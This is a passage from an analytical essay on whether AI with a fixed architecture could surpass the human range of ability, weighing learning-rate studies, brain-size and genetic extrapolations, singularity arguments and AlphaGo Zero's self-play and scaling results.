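Barnett's other explanation is that people differ much less in how fast they learn than in what they have learned. Magnus Carlsen has played chess for several hours a day since he was five, so his lead over someone who never plays comes mostly from practice. A fair comparison would be with people who have practised as much. Machines can be highly competent but learn slowly. By Barnett's figures, AlphaGo needed about 100 million games to reach the level of the Go champion Lee Sedol, who had played about 50,000.

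Literacy shows how much teaching alone can raise ability. Barnett quotes the educator Sal Khan's estimate that about 15% of people in the more literate parts of Western Europe could read 400 years ago, compared with nearly everyone today. The increase came from schooling, since brains can hardly have changed in that time. Khan suspects that we underestimate how many people could master calculus, just as a priest of that period would have underestimated how many could learn to read. That is possible, but the spread of literacy doesn't show that every other skill is equally teachable.

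The weaker version of the explanation is that people with equal background knowledge and motivation learn new tasks at roughly equal rates. The stronger version is that most people could learn anything the best people can, if they really tried.

Koedinger and colleagues provided the best-known test of the milder claim in 2023, in a paper that reported an "astonishing regularity" in how fast students learn. They used records of 1.3 million practice attempts by nearly 7,000 students on tutoring software, online courses and educational games. The subjects included mathematics, science and languages, from primary school to college. Lee, Klotz and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate*, describe the model, which fits a straight line to each student's progress on each skill:

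ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + bT

Here p is the chance of a correct answer on the first try and T is the number of earlier attempts at the skill. The left-hand side is the log-odds of success, which is 0 when p is 50% and about 1.39 when p is 80%. The starting level a and the learning rate b both depend partly on the student and partly on the skill.

Students' starting knowledge varied widely. A student at the 25th percentile needed about 13 attempts to reach 80% accuracy, and one at the 75th needed about four. Learning rates varied much less. If both started from the same level, a student at the 25th percentile of learning rate needed about eight attempts and one at the 75th about seven. Carnegie Mellon University's *The Myth of the Fast Learner* quotes Koedinger as concluding that gaps in achievement come from differences in opportunities to learn.

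Other studies have found the same pattern in new data. *Replicating an “Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate”* reports it among more than 15,000 students of school geometry. *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not* reports that in college chemistry, students with weak mathematics started behind but learned at nearly the same rate as the rest. Beauchesne, Maroti and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized AI Practice Replicates Learning Rate Regularity at Scale*, studied 7,161 users of an app whose exercises were written by AI. Differences in starting knowledge spread the middle half of users from about 3 to 12 attempts, while differences in learning rate spread them only from 7 to 8. The second range may be partly an artefact, because models of this kind pull each student's estimated rate towards the average when they have little data on that student, and the median user had practised only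 three skills.

The main weakness is that everyone uses much the same model. Lee and colleagues refitted it to 26 of the original 27 datasets and got nearly the same results. They then kept only each student's first ten attempts at each skill, which they could usefully do for 20 of the datasets. The spread in learning rates grew by a median of 118%, while the spread in starting knowledge barely changed.

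One likely reason is that people usually improve quickly at first and then more slowly, so a straight line fitted to five attempts is steeper than one fitted to a hundred. The original analysis mixed short and long practice sequences. In one dataset, 16% of the sequences were longer than ten attempts, but they contained 80% of the observations.

In the full data, the median average learning rate was 0.088 and the median standard deviation was 0.025, so a student one standard deviation above average learned about 1.8 times as fast as one who was one standard deviation below. With only the first ten attempts, the average rate was 0.126 and the standard deviation would be roughly 0.055, which raises the ratio to about 2.5. This calculation is rough because it combines medians from different datasets, but it suggests that "similar" overstates how close the learning rates were even in the original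 result, and that the size of the difference depends a lot on which attempts are counted.

Skycak, in *Critique of Paper*, makes a more basic objection. Students usually read a text or hear a lecture before they practise, and the model counts what they learn from this as starting knowledge. He imagines one student who is right 75% of the time after the lesson and reaches 80% in three or four attempts, and another who begins at 55% and needs 13. The first gains 0.29 in log-odds over about 3.5 attempts, a rate of 0.08. The second gains 1.19 over 13 attempts, a rate of 0.09. Under the model, the second student is therefore the slightly faster learner, but most teachers would call the first one faster if both knew nothing about the topic before the lesson.

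I think this is a serious objection, because learning a lot from a brief explanation is much of what people mean by being quick. Skycak's own evidence for large differences is weaker. He taught calculus to a gifted boy who solved about 400 problems in a year and got the top mark in a national exam. A class of five, selected for doing well in mathematics, did about 4,000 questions each and averaged 3.6 out of 5. But the boy had already spent three years discussing mathematics with Skycak every weekend, and we can't infer from one remarkable pupil how learning ability varies among everyone else.

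The studies also cover only favourable conditions, in which students get immediate feedback, hints and repeated chances to practise a small, well-defined skill. Earlier research on classroom learning found substantial differences in how much time students needed. Research mathematicians have to work out for themselves which skills a problem requires, and nobody gives them feedback after each attempt. The regularity therefore supports Barnett's milder claim when the skill is finding the area of a circle, but gives much less support to the bolder claim that most people could learn to do what the best researchers do.

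### Converting the human range into computation

If differences in ability were entirely differences in brain size, one could try to express them as differences in the size of a neural network. A writer on the forum LessWrong attempted this in 2025. tickybob (2025), in *How many OOMs of compute span the human range?*, asks how many orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, of computation separate a median person from the greatest genius in history. The calculation has five steps:

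1. The number of neurons in the human cortex has a standard deviation of 10–17% of the average. Take 17%.
2. Brain volume, which stands in for neuron count, accounts for about 5% of the variance in intelligence.
3. Now suppose that neuron count accounted for all of it. Since 1/√0.05 is about 4.47, the spread would have to be 4.47 times as wide, and 4.47 × 17% is 76%.
4. The most extreme of ten billion people should be about 6.5 standard deviations above average. That person would have 1 + 0.76 × 6.5 = 5.9 times the median number of "effective" neurons, or roughly six times.
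5. A Transformer with six times as many weights needs about 36 times the computation to train well, because a larger network also needs proportionally more data, and 6 × 6 = 36.

By this estimate, the upper half of the human range spans about one and a half orders of magnitude, slightly less than the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4. tickybob calls the estimate a toy model and concludes that AI might go from human level to far above it within a few years.

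The third step treats a correlation as a cause. If 5% of the variance is shared, the correlation is about 0.22, so people with 17% more neurons score on average 0.22 standard deviations higher. Dividing 17% by 0.22 again gives about 76% more neurons per standard deviation. The step therefore holds only if adding 17% more neurons to a brain would raise its score by the same 0.22 standard deviations. But good childhood nutrition, for example, might increase both brain size and test scores. In that case, extra neurons alone would raise ability less, and a genius would need the equivalent of many more of them.

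tickybob says that the conclusion isn't sensitive to the 5% figure, but it is fairly sensitive. With the highest correlation that Pietschnig and colleagues obtained, 0.37, the outlier has four times the median number of neurons and the computation is 16 times as great. With their lowest, 0.10, the figures are 12 and about 145.

The fourth step assumes that effective neuron count follows a bell curve. In the comments, niplav suggested that ability might instead be a product of many factors, like publication rate in Shockley's model, which would give it a much longer upper tail. tickybob replied that intelligence scores do look close to a bell curve, and another reader pointed out that test publishers rescale them until they do. The choice of distribution greatly affects the estimate. If each standard deviation multiplied the effective neuron count by 1.76, instead of adding 76% of the median,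 the outlier would have about 39 times the median count, and the training computation would be about 1,550 times as great.

The bell curve also gives absurd results below the average. At 1.3 standard deviations below it, an IQ of about 80, the effective neuron count is 1 − 0.76 × 1.3, or almost exactly zero. Roughly one person in eleven would have a negative count. Because this linear relationship fails so close to the average, it is a poor guide to someone 6.5 standard deviations above it.

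The factor of 36 assumes that the larger network trains on six times as much data, but a genius doesn't live six times as long as other people. With equal experience, the factor would be about six.

The commenter Raphael Roche raised the more general problem that training improves a network without adding neurons. A calculation that converts all differences in human ability into neuron count ignores what people have learned.

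## The argument from human differences to AI beyond human level

People draw three conclusions from the differences between humans, and often conflate them. The weakest is that ability above the best human level is possible. A stronger one is that an AI could exceed that level with its existing design. The strongest is that it would do so soon after reaching human parity.

AI beyond human level is possible if the human brain isn't close to the limit of what a physical system can do. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, argues that it would be surprising if evolution had recently run into such a limit. This argument doesn't depend on people differing from one another. Exceeding human level within a fixed design also requires that a design allow a wider range of ability than its existing examples show, and that an AI at human level not already be at the top of its own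 design's range. How soon this could happen also depends on how much work each improvement takes and how quickly anyone can do it. The small difference between two brains is evidence about speed only if differences that are small in biology also take little engineering work to produce.

### Damaged copies and best designs

Grace denies that last premise. She imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look much the same, although some reach a few hundred miles per hour and others barely move. Their owner is also building a car, which can't yet keep up with the slowest of them. Because the others are so alike, the owner expects the new car to be going very fast soon after it reaches two miles per hour. But a slow rocket car may just have a broken fuel tank. An afternoon of tinkering would fix it, because almost all the work of designing a fast car has already gone into it. The home-made car has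 had none of that work and might need another two centuries of it.

Similarly, a weak human mind may be a damaged copy of a good design, whereas the best AI of its day is the best design its builders have. If mutation load accounts for much of the range of human ability, that range is weak evidence of how hard the design is to improve. Grace grants that the range would be informative if the harm done by a typical mutation were closely related to the difficulty of designing a slightly better brain, but there is no obvious reason why it should be.

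The analogy is weaker where people differ because of what they have learned. Someone who has never studied chess plays worse than a grandmaster at least partly for lack of practice, not because of a damaged brain, and could play much better with the same brain. A trained AI might also be able to do much more with further learning on the same architecture.

The reader who suggested that one design might allow a wider range of ability than people show also thought that computers could quickly become better examples of the same design. Grace asked how, and replied that a broken object is easy to improve because somebody already has the good design, but state-of-the-art AI is by definition the best AI anyone has designed. Since so much effort goes into the field, she thought it would be strange to have a good design but only broken, easily fixed copies of it.

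Grace's answer deals with speed and leaves the question of range open. It also suits cars better than neural networks. A sound car performs as designed once it is built, but a network still needs training. Its builders could have a good design for years without knowing how much it can do, because they lack the data, the computation or a good enough training method. The best network they have trained so far may be well short of the best the design allows. Grace is probably right that a busy field leaves few easy repairs undone, so any unused range is more likely to take a lot of resources to reach, or to be somewhere nobody has thought to look.

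### What the evolution of the brain adds

Yudkowsky's evidence in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* comes mainly from differences between species. Since a chimpanzee is not a damaged copy of a human, this evidence avoids the problem of damaged copies.

Yudkowsky starts with the human brain's energy use, which is about 20% of the body's total. Suppose a mutation let the brain do the same work with 19%. If more thinking were of little use to the animal, or more neurons added little thinking, the brain should then evolve to be smaller, just as people whose rooms are already bright enough spend less on lighting when bulbs become more efficient. But our ancestors' brains grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Yudkowsky concludes that better algorithms for processing information made extra neurons more valuable.

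He also argues that improvements did not become much harder to find. By his rough dates, 3.2 million years separate *Australopithecus* from *Homo erectus*, and 1.8 million separate *Homo erectus* from modern humans. Intervals between named fossils prove little by themselves, as he recognises, so he adds some population genetics. If a new mutation gives its carriers a reproductive advantage s, its chance of spreading through a whole population of size N is about 2s, and the time it takes, in generations, is about

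2 ln(N) / s

In a population of 500,000, a mutation that gives its carriers a 3% advantage has a 6% chance of spreading to the whole population, and doing so takes 875 generations. With an advantage of 0.3%, the chance falls to 0.6% and the time rises to 8,750 generations. If each improvement to the brain had helped its carriers far less than the one before, the brain's evolution would have almost stopped.

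But natural selection favors better thinking only insofar as it leads to more offspring. Yudkowsky concedes that a slight mental advantage may have led to disproportionately more offspring, for example if everyone wanted the cleverest mate. Selection on the brain probably also intensified over time. Either effect could partly hide diminishing returns to thinking itself.

Another difficulty is that much of the human lead over chimpanzees may be a one-time gain. Language lets knowledge build up across generations, and a species can acquire language only once. Yudkowsky replies that humans may have only barely gained this ability to build up knowledge. We pass on skills slowly and badly, whereas AI systems might transfer them in full.

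The implications for a fixed design are much less clear. Yudkowsky thinks that most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees is in algorithms rather than size, which sounds more like a new architecture than a larger network. Yet he also says that a human brain looks like a scaled-up chimpanzee brain, with a larger prefrontal cortex and many small adjustments, because evolution had too few generations to build a new organ. Whether the two brains share a design depends on how many adjustments it takes to make a new design. His argument doesn't depend on the answer, since he expects large gains by any available route. The evidence therefore supports the possibility of superhuman ability, and to some extent the speed of reaching it, better than it supports reaching it with an unchanged design.

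### Pushing human differences further

The most direct argument for a fixed design is in a reader's 2013 comment on a post by Bryan Caplan on the economics website Econlib. Caplan (2013) gave two reasons to doubt that AI would reach superintelligence. People with high IQs don't keep getting smarter, even if they study intelligence for a living, and self-reinforcing processes in the real world eventually level off. The reply was signed only "Carl" and was probably by Carl Shulman, who had written with the philosopher Nick Bostrom about how hard it was for intelligence to evolve.

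Carl answered that people lack the technology to re-engineer themselves, whereas programmers already improve software. He then argued that optimising what already varies among people would be enough. Ability varies with brain size, and ten times as many neurons would be far outside the human range. It also varies with genes, and nobody has all the favourable variants. Someone who did would be much smarter than anyone ever observed. Neither change needs a better architecture than the brain's, though the first needs a larger brain.

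If the standard deviation of neuron count is at most 17% of the average, as in tickybob's calculation, the example of a brain with ten times as many neurons is more than 50 standard deviations above the average. The weak correlation among ordinary brains gives almost no evidence about what would happen that far from the average.

The physicist Stephen Hsu (2014) works out the genetic example in *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits*. Suppose that N places in the genome affect intelligence, each with a favourable and an unfavourable version, and that their small, equal effects add up. One standard deviation of ability then corresponds to roughly √N extra favourable versions, or 100 if N is 10,000. The mathematician John von Neumann, whom Hsu puts at perhaps six standard deviations above average, would have had about 600 more favourable versions than the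 average person. Someone with nearly all of them would be about 100 standard deviations above average.

The figure of 100 ignores how common each version is. In a more detailed example, Hsu gives each unfavourable version a frequency of 10%. The average person then has 1,000 of them, and someone three standard deviations above average has 900, so one standard deviation corresponds to having about 33 fewer. Removing all 1,000 would raise ability by about 30 standard deviations, which is still five times von Neumann's lead. The gain is smaller than 100 because most people already have most of the favourable versions.

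N, the number of relevant places in the genome, is also uncertain. Hsu estimated 10,000 from a signal of about 40 genetic differences per standard deviation, which is smaller than the statistical noise of 50 to 100. With only 1,000 relevant places and the same 10% frequency, the maximum would be about ten standard deviations above average.

It is hard to say what 30 standard deviations of intelligence would mean, since nobody in any population ranks that high. Hsu's number measures a sum of genetic effects, and it measures ability only if each additional favourable variant adds the same amount.

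Hsu's evidence that the effects of gene variants add up is that the similarity between relatives' scores rises roughly in proportion to their shared genes. He also explains why interactions between genes would rarely show. If two variants each have a frequency of 10% and occur independently, only 1% of people have both. Hsu notes that differences among people can therefore be almost linear even if the underlying genetics is not. That weakens the extrapolation, because a person three standard deviations above average lacks only 100 of the average person's 1,000 unfavourable variants. The extrapolation removes all 1,000, and the gains could easily level off after the first 100.

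Selective breeding is the best evidence that additive effects can go far beyond the observed range. Hsu quotes the geneticist James Crow on an experiment in which breeders began selecting maize for oil content in the late nineteenth century. After more than 100 generations, the high-oil and low-oil strains differed by about 32 of the original standard deviations, and selection for high oil was still working. Hsu also says that wild chickens lay about one egg a month, while farm chickens lay almost one a day, a rate that probably no wild chicken ever reached.

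Breeding also gives reasons for caution. The 32 standard deviations are the distance between two strains that breeders pushed in opposite directions, so neither moved that far from the starting point. New mutations may have helped over so many generations, whereas Hsu's calculation uses only variants that already exist. Breeding for one trait can damage others. Dairy cows bred for high yields have tended to become less fertile, and fast-growing meat chickens often go lame. There are also physical limits: a hen that lays almost daily can barely lay more often, because each egg takes about a day to form. Breeding therefore makes a brain better than von Neumann's quite believable, but it is weak evidence for anything like 30 standard deviations, particularly in a trait as complicated as thinking.

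If Hsu is roughly right, the human design allows much more than any person has shown, as Grace's reader suggested designs might. But in Hsu's account, most of the variants involved are fairly rare and harmful, so removing them is more like repairing the rocket car than designing a faster one. An AI at human level would gain in the same way only if it also had many removable faults, and we can't learn whether it would by counting human gene variants.

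### Extendible methods

Chalmers argues from how people would build AI, not from how brains differ. He calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Human reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't obviously extendible, since better sex doesn't produce cleverer babies. Copying a brain into software isn't either, because making the copy more accurate eventually stops making it more intelligent. Machine learning looks much more promising, since developers can improve the learning algorithm or extend the learning process. His argument has three premises:

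1. If people create human-level AI, they will do so by an extendible method.
2. They will soon be able to extend that method.
3. Extending it will produce AI above human level.

Chalmers says that the last two premises follow from the definition of "extendible", so only the first needs defending. He defends it by arguing that if AI is possible at all, a learning or evolutionary process should be able to produce it. He adds that even a method that isn't extendible, such as copying a brain, would probably help people find an extendible one.

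The third premise doesn't quite follow from the definition. Chalmers counts an AI as human-level if it is at least as intelligent as an average person, and as above human level only if it is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. Slightly improving an AI of average human intelligence would make it only slightly more intelligent than the average person. Developers might have to extend the method many times to surpass the most intelligent person, and it could stop working before then. The argument is much stronger for an AI that already matches the most intelligent person, because any improvement would put it above human level.

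Chalmers's argument also doesn't show that the architecture would stay the same. Longer training changes only a network's weights, and a better learning algorithm can also leave the architecture unchanged. But his conclusion would also hold if developers matched human ability using one architecture and exceeded it using another.

Chalmers relies on his "proportionality thesis" to argue from AI slightly above human level to AI far above it. The thesis holds that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His main support is again a difference between people. He suggests that Alan Turing's design ability was only a relatively small step above the average person's, but that this step allowed him to design a computer when the average person would have designed nothing important.

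### Objections about growth

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, finds two faults in this example. First, it comes from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries remained, so it can't show that returns will stay high through many rounds of improvement. Second, it confuses intelligence with design ability. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers. If we compare design ability instead, it is hard to see why the gap between Turing and an average person should count as small. The second fault is especially damaging to the argument from human differences, because its proponents often compare people's brains to show that they are close and then compare their work to show that they are far apart.

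Thorstad also criticizes the broader prediction that AI will improve itself faster and faster until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad thinks such extraordinary claims need much better evidence than their supporters have given, and he offers several reasons to expect slower growth.

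Good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it led to less than one. Computer chips kept improving between 1971 and 2014 only because spending and staff grew enough to offset an eighteen-fold fall in research productivity. Energy, materials and factories also impose physical limits, and one slow step can hold up everything else. If a ten-month project includes a month of waiting for an experiment that nobody can hurry, the project can become at most ten times as fast, however much the other nine months are shortened.

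Thorstad also argues that ability grows more slowly than the resources behind it. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. In chess and Go, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in Elo rating. But this comparison depends on the scale, because a linear rise in Elo rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning.

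These objections weaken the prediction of rapid, sustained growth much more than they weaken the claim that AI can pass the best human. Thorstad doesn't say that an intelligence explosion is physically impossible, and he accepts that diminishing returns may not seriously hinder research that goes only a little beyond current knowledge. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025) reply to critics like him in *Rebooting the Singularity* by separating a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one. They argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying for safety and much easier to defend.

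Diminishing returns also don't show where growth would end. Chalmers considers a 10% gain in intelligence followed by gains of 5%, 2.5% and so on, which would compound to only about 21%. If the first gain were 100% and later gains halved in the same way, intelligence would increase nearly fivefold. Caplan is therefore right to expect self-improvement to level off, but he gives no reason why it should do so near the human level.

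François Chollet, an AI researcher, objects to the view of intelligence behind these predictions. In a 2017 essay, he argued that intelligence is always specialised for some environment, and that most human ability comes from civilisation, including its books and tools, rather than from individual brains. If so, a better brain alone would not set off an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky had considered a similar argument in 2013. He accepted that no single brain could have discovered and harnessed electricity, but replied that chimpanzees able to share skills directly would probably not understand linear algebra in a million years, because shared knowledge helps only those who can use it. An AI trained on human writing also starts with much of civilisation's knowledge.

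Thorstad reports that Chollet later defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it started with, how much experience it had and how unfamiliar the tasks were. By that standard, a program that became the world's best Go player by playing 100 million games might be no more intelligent than before. It would still win, and a similar gain in drug design would still produce drugs. But if its skill grew without its efficiency improving, the system might need as much practice for every new task, and many tasks don't allow that much.

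### Size, speed and copying

An AI at human level would have some advantages that no person has, and these don't depend on how people differ. One is the ability to grow. The birth canal and the need for food limit the size of a human brain, but developers can add nodes to a network for as long as they can pay for them. This advantage counts only if a "fixed architecture" can include a network that grows while its design stays the same. Yudkowsky thinks extra computing power alone might be enough to start runaway growth in a design that could already improve itself a little, but he sees almost no way to estimate how likely that is.

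Greater speed, by contrast, changes neither the network nor its weights. Brains work through at most about 100 steps in sequence per second, while computer processors manage billions. Chalmers doesn't count speed as intelligence, and Yudkowsky doubts that sped-up people would be superintelligent. He points out that someone unable to grasp linear algebra could, with unlimited time and paper, simulate von Neumann's brain by hand and still not understand the subject. Speed is still very useful to a system that is already competent. A mathematician who could do a year's thinking in an afternoon would try many more approaches before a deadline. Similarly, faster hardware lets an AI do more search in the same time.

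Copying also leaves the network fixed. Each new human expert needs decades of upbringing and education, but a developer can copy a trained network as soon as a computer is available to run it. As Carl noted, average ability would then be close to maximum ability, because every worker could be a copy of the best one.

How much the copies would add is less certain. In an online discussion of *Rebooting the Singularity*, Kirk-Giannini imagined a machine that could duplicate Ava, a talented AI researcher. A company that keeps hiring engineers has to accept weaker ones, whereas each duplicate would be as good as the original and could retrain in something new. A critic agreed that the first few copies would add roughly as much as Ava herself, but expected diminishing returns after that, because a company of only Avas would share all her blind spots and science often advances through disagreement.

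Developers can give the copies different problems or let them try different approaches to the same one. If the copies try different approaches, they can solve a problem that a single attempt would usually fail to solve, provided the group can recognise the right answer when one copy finds it.

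## Self-play and search in board games

In October 2017 DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero, a program that began by placing Go stones at random and within three days was beating an earlier version of AlphaGo that had defeated a champion. Its network kept the same design and number of nodes throughout training. This is the clearest case of a network with a fixed architecture exceeding human ability, and later experiments with the same method show some of the points at which such a network stops improving.

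In Go, two players compete for territory by taking turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. A player who completely surrounds a group of the opponent's stones removes it from the board.

### One round of the loop

AlphaGo Zero's network takes a board position and produces two outputs, as Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues explain in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. The first, p, gives a probability for each of the 361 points on the board and for passing. The second, v, is a number between −1 and 1 that estimates who will win.

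A tree search then uses both outputs to look ahead. It runs 1,600 simulations before each move. Each simulation starts from the current position and repeatedly follows the move with the highest value of Q + U, where

U ∝ P × √(total visits) / (1 + N)

Q is the average value of the positions the search has reached through that move, P is the probability the network gave the move, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. The search therefore tries moves with high P early, but U shrinks with every visit, so the search keeps returning to a move only if it leads to good positions. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the search averages the result into Q for every move on the path.

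Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 60% and move B only 10%. The search spends 400 simulations on A, finds that it tends to go badly, and spends 1,120 on B and 80 on the other moves. The visit shares, π, are then 25% for A, 70% for B and 5% for the others. These shares are usually a much better guide to the position than the network's own probabilities, and the program chooses its move from them.

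When the game ends, the rules determine the winner, z, which is 1 or −1. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

plus a small penalty on large weights. The first term is small if the network predicted the winner, and the second is small if its probabilities resemble the search's. In the example, training would push A down towards 25% and B up towards 70%. The next search of a similar position would begin with B near the top of the list, and could spend its 1,600 simulations looking further ahead.

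The program played 25,000 games against itself in each batch. It added random noise to the network's probabilities so that the search would occasionally try moves the network rated poorly. A network with new weights had to win more than 55% of 400 test games against the current best network before it could generate self-play games, which made it unlikely that a weaker network would replace the best one by luck.

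### Expert iteration and amplification

The same idea appeared elsewhere in 2017 under the name expert iteration. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) describes it as pairing a tree search, which acts as a strong but slow expert, with a neural network that learns quickly from it.

In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano calls the extra computation in a self-improvement loop "amplification" and the training that teaches the system to manage without it "distillation". This pattern can also apply outside games. For example, a question-answering system might break a question into parts, answer each one and combine the answers. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018), Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei developed this into a training method for tasks too complicated for a person to judge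 directly.

Christiano also points out that AlphaGo Zero's loop moves towards a fixed point, where amplifying the network no longer changes its answers. That could happen because the network already plays perfectly, or because the search and the network misjudge the same positions and so can't correct each other. The loop could also stall before reaching a fixed point if the network is too small to reproduce the search's output. Experiments on board games have found likely examples of all three.

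### The results of 2017

DeepMind ran the loop twice, each time from random weights. The first network had 20 residual blocks, small groups of layers with a shortcut that adds each block's input to its output. It trained for three days on 4.9 million games. After 36 hours it was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, a version that had trained for several months. AlphaGo Lee had beaten Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one in 2016. After 72 hours the new program beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to nil, running on four of Google's specialised AI chips while AlphaGo Lee used 48.

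The second network had 40 blocks and trained for 40 days on 29 million games. Silver and colleagues then held a tournament with five seconds per move.

| Player | Uses search | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 blocks | Yes | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's 40-block network alone | No | 3,055 |

AlphaGo Master had beaten top professionals 60–0 online, and AlphaGo Fan had beaten the European champion, Fan Hui. The researchers included the games against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol when calculating the ratings, because ratings from self-play alone would have been unrealistically high.

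The larger network was trained from scratch, so neither network grew during training. People re-tuned the search settings between runs but did not intervene during them. So, taking the question strictly, a fixed network went from random play to well beyond the best human. The 20-block network did this in days, whereas Go programs as a field had taken more than 30 years to cross the human range.

In a further experiment, the researchers trained the same 20-block design to predict the moves in human games. It predicted professionals' moves more accurately than the self-taught network did (54% against 49%), but within 24 hours the self-taught program was beating it. Because the two programs had the same architecture, the difference in playing strength came from their training.

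In December 2017 DeepMind extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) under the name AlphaZero, training a separate network for each game. AlphaZero also started from random weights and the rules, and it reached superhuman play in chess, shogi and Go.

### How much of the strength came from search

Without search, the 40-block network was rated 2,130 Elo points below the full program. By the rating formula, it would score about one point in 200,000 games against the full program. The network without search was also rated 89 points below AlphaGo Fan and 684 below AlphaGo Lee.

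The network alone was probably also weaker than the best humans. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) converts AlphaGo Lee's 4–1 victory over Lee Sedol into a 240-point rating lead, which would put him at about 3,500. The network alone would then score about 7% against him. Five games are too few for a reliable rating, but the gap is large enough that the network alone was very likely at a professional rather than superhuman level.

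The newer program KataGo shows the same pattern. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo's strongest network of 2022 played like a weak professional without search and became superhuman beyond about 128 simulations per move. With 512 simulations, it would have been rated more than 600 points above the top-ranked person. These figures are uncertain because KataGo was compared with people indirectly, through a chain of other programs. Even so, the search required was small, since AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations in about 0.4 seconds.

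More search keeps improving play without any change to the weights, but each gain takes more additional search than the last. The same team extrapolated that a fiftyfold increase in search would add about 834 points, or roughly 150 per doubling.

The search's strength depended on what the network had learned. At the start of training, when the weights were random, the same search played randomly. Distillation also moved a great deal of skill into the weights. Without search, AlphaGo Zero's network played only slightly worse than AlphaGo Fan, which used search spread over 176 graphics processors. But after 40 days of learning to copy the search, the network alone was still more than 2,000 Elo points weaker than the network with search.

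### Separating the design from the training

AlphaGo Zero also had a better architecture than AlphaGo Lee, so its 100–0 win doesn't show how much self-play alone achieved. AlphaGo Lee used one network to propose moves and another to predict the winner. Both were convolutional networks, which apply the same small pattern detectors everywhere on the board. AlphaGo Zero combined the two tasks in one network and added residual shortcuts, which DeepMind took from image recognition research.

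Silver and colleagues measured the effect of the design by training four networks, one for each combination of old and new features, on the same two million self-play games. Residual blocks added more than 600 Elo points, and combining the policy and value networks added about another 600. Together they added about 1,200 points, which gives the newer design an expected score of 99.9% against the older one.

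Some of that gain may have come from size, since the residual networks had 20 blocks of two convolutional layers each, whereas the older type had 12 layers in all. Size can't explain the benefit of combining the two networks, because the combined network was the smaller option. The researchers attribute that benefit partly to faster evaluation, but mainly to training on both tasks, which led the network towards a description of the board that was useful for both.

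The experiment might also understate the difference over a whole run, because all four networks learned from games that the new design produced. An old-style network running its own loop would have learned from its own, presumably weaker, games.

Training still contributed more than the design. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) charts Crazy Stone, an earlier Go program, at a rating of about 1,900. The loop began with random play, far below that level, and ended at 5,185, so it gained well over 3,000 points without a change of design. The new design also was not necessary for beating the best people, since AlphaGo Lee had done so with the old one, although it had learned from human games first.

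### The limit for a network of a given size

In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) tested how strong networks of different sizes can become through self-play. They used AlphaZero's method on two smaller games, Connect Four and Pentago, in which players try to line up four and five pieces respectively. The networks all had the same layers, with 4 to 256 nodes in each hidden layer. Neumann and Gros trained each network six times.

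With enough training, playing strength rose as a power of the number of weights, N. In Connect Four the exponent was 0.88, which means that the expected score of player i against player j is

E = 1 / (1 + (Nⱼ/Nᵢ)^0.88)

If player i has ten times as many weights, E is 1/(1 + 10^(−0.88)), or about 0.88. This is an advantage of 400 × 0.88 × log₁₀(10) = 352 rating points, and a hundred times as many weights would give 704. The exponent for Pentago was almost the same, 0.87. The prediction errors of language models follow similar scaling laws.

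For a fixed network, the more important finding is that gains shrank during training. This happened at every network size, and the ratings converged on a limiting curve. A network on that curve has nearly all the strength it will get from the loop, and another 352 points would require about ten times as many weights, not more games. So in these games, the strict and looser senses of the question have different answers.

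AlphaGo Zero may have run into this kind of limit. Its rating improved very little late in training. Neumann and Gros calculate that, if their results carried over to Go, a network up to 100 times as large could have reached a higher rating with the same training time. They warn that the results may not carry over, since Go is much more complicated and AlphaGo Zero used a different kind of network. A larger network also takes longer to evaluate each position. When they gave every player the same computation per move, the advantage of size eventually disappeared.

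### Trading training for search

A game-playing program can still search more after its network has stopped improving. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how far search can substitute for training in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Jones trained about 200 networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and tested them with different amounts of search. On the largest board, using ten times as much computation for training could reduce the search needed for the same playing strength by a factor of about 15, until no search remained.

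This is useful to a developer who has to answer millions of queries and would rather spend computation once on training than on search for every query. But extra training replaces less search in a strictly fixed network than these results suggest. Jones increased training computation by making networks deeper and wider as well as by training them for longer, so some of the reduction in search came from larger networks.

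Jones also found that strength rose by about 500 points for every tenfold increase in training computation. A player with twice as much computation as its opponent should therefore win about 70% of the time, which Jones rounds to two-thirds. He compares this to a simple contest in which two players draw random numbers, one draws twice as many as the other, and the highest number wins. The player with more draws wins exactly two-thirds of the time. Hex might work similarly, with extra computation giving a player more strategies to choose from, but he considers this no more than a suggestive coincidence.

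### Perfect play

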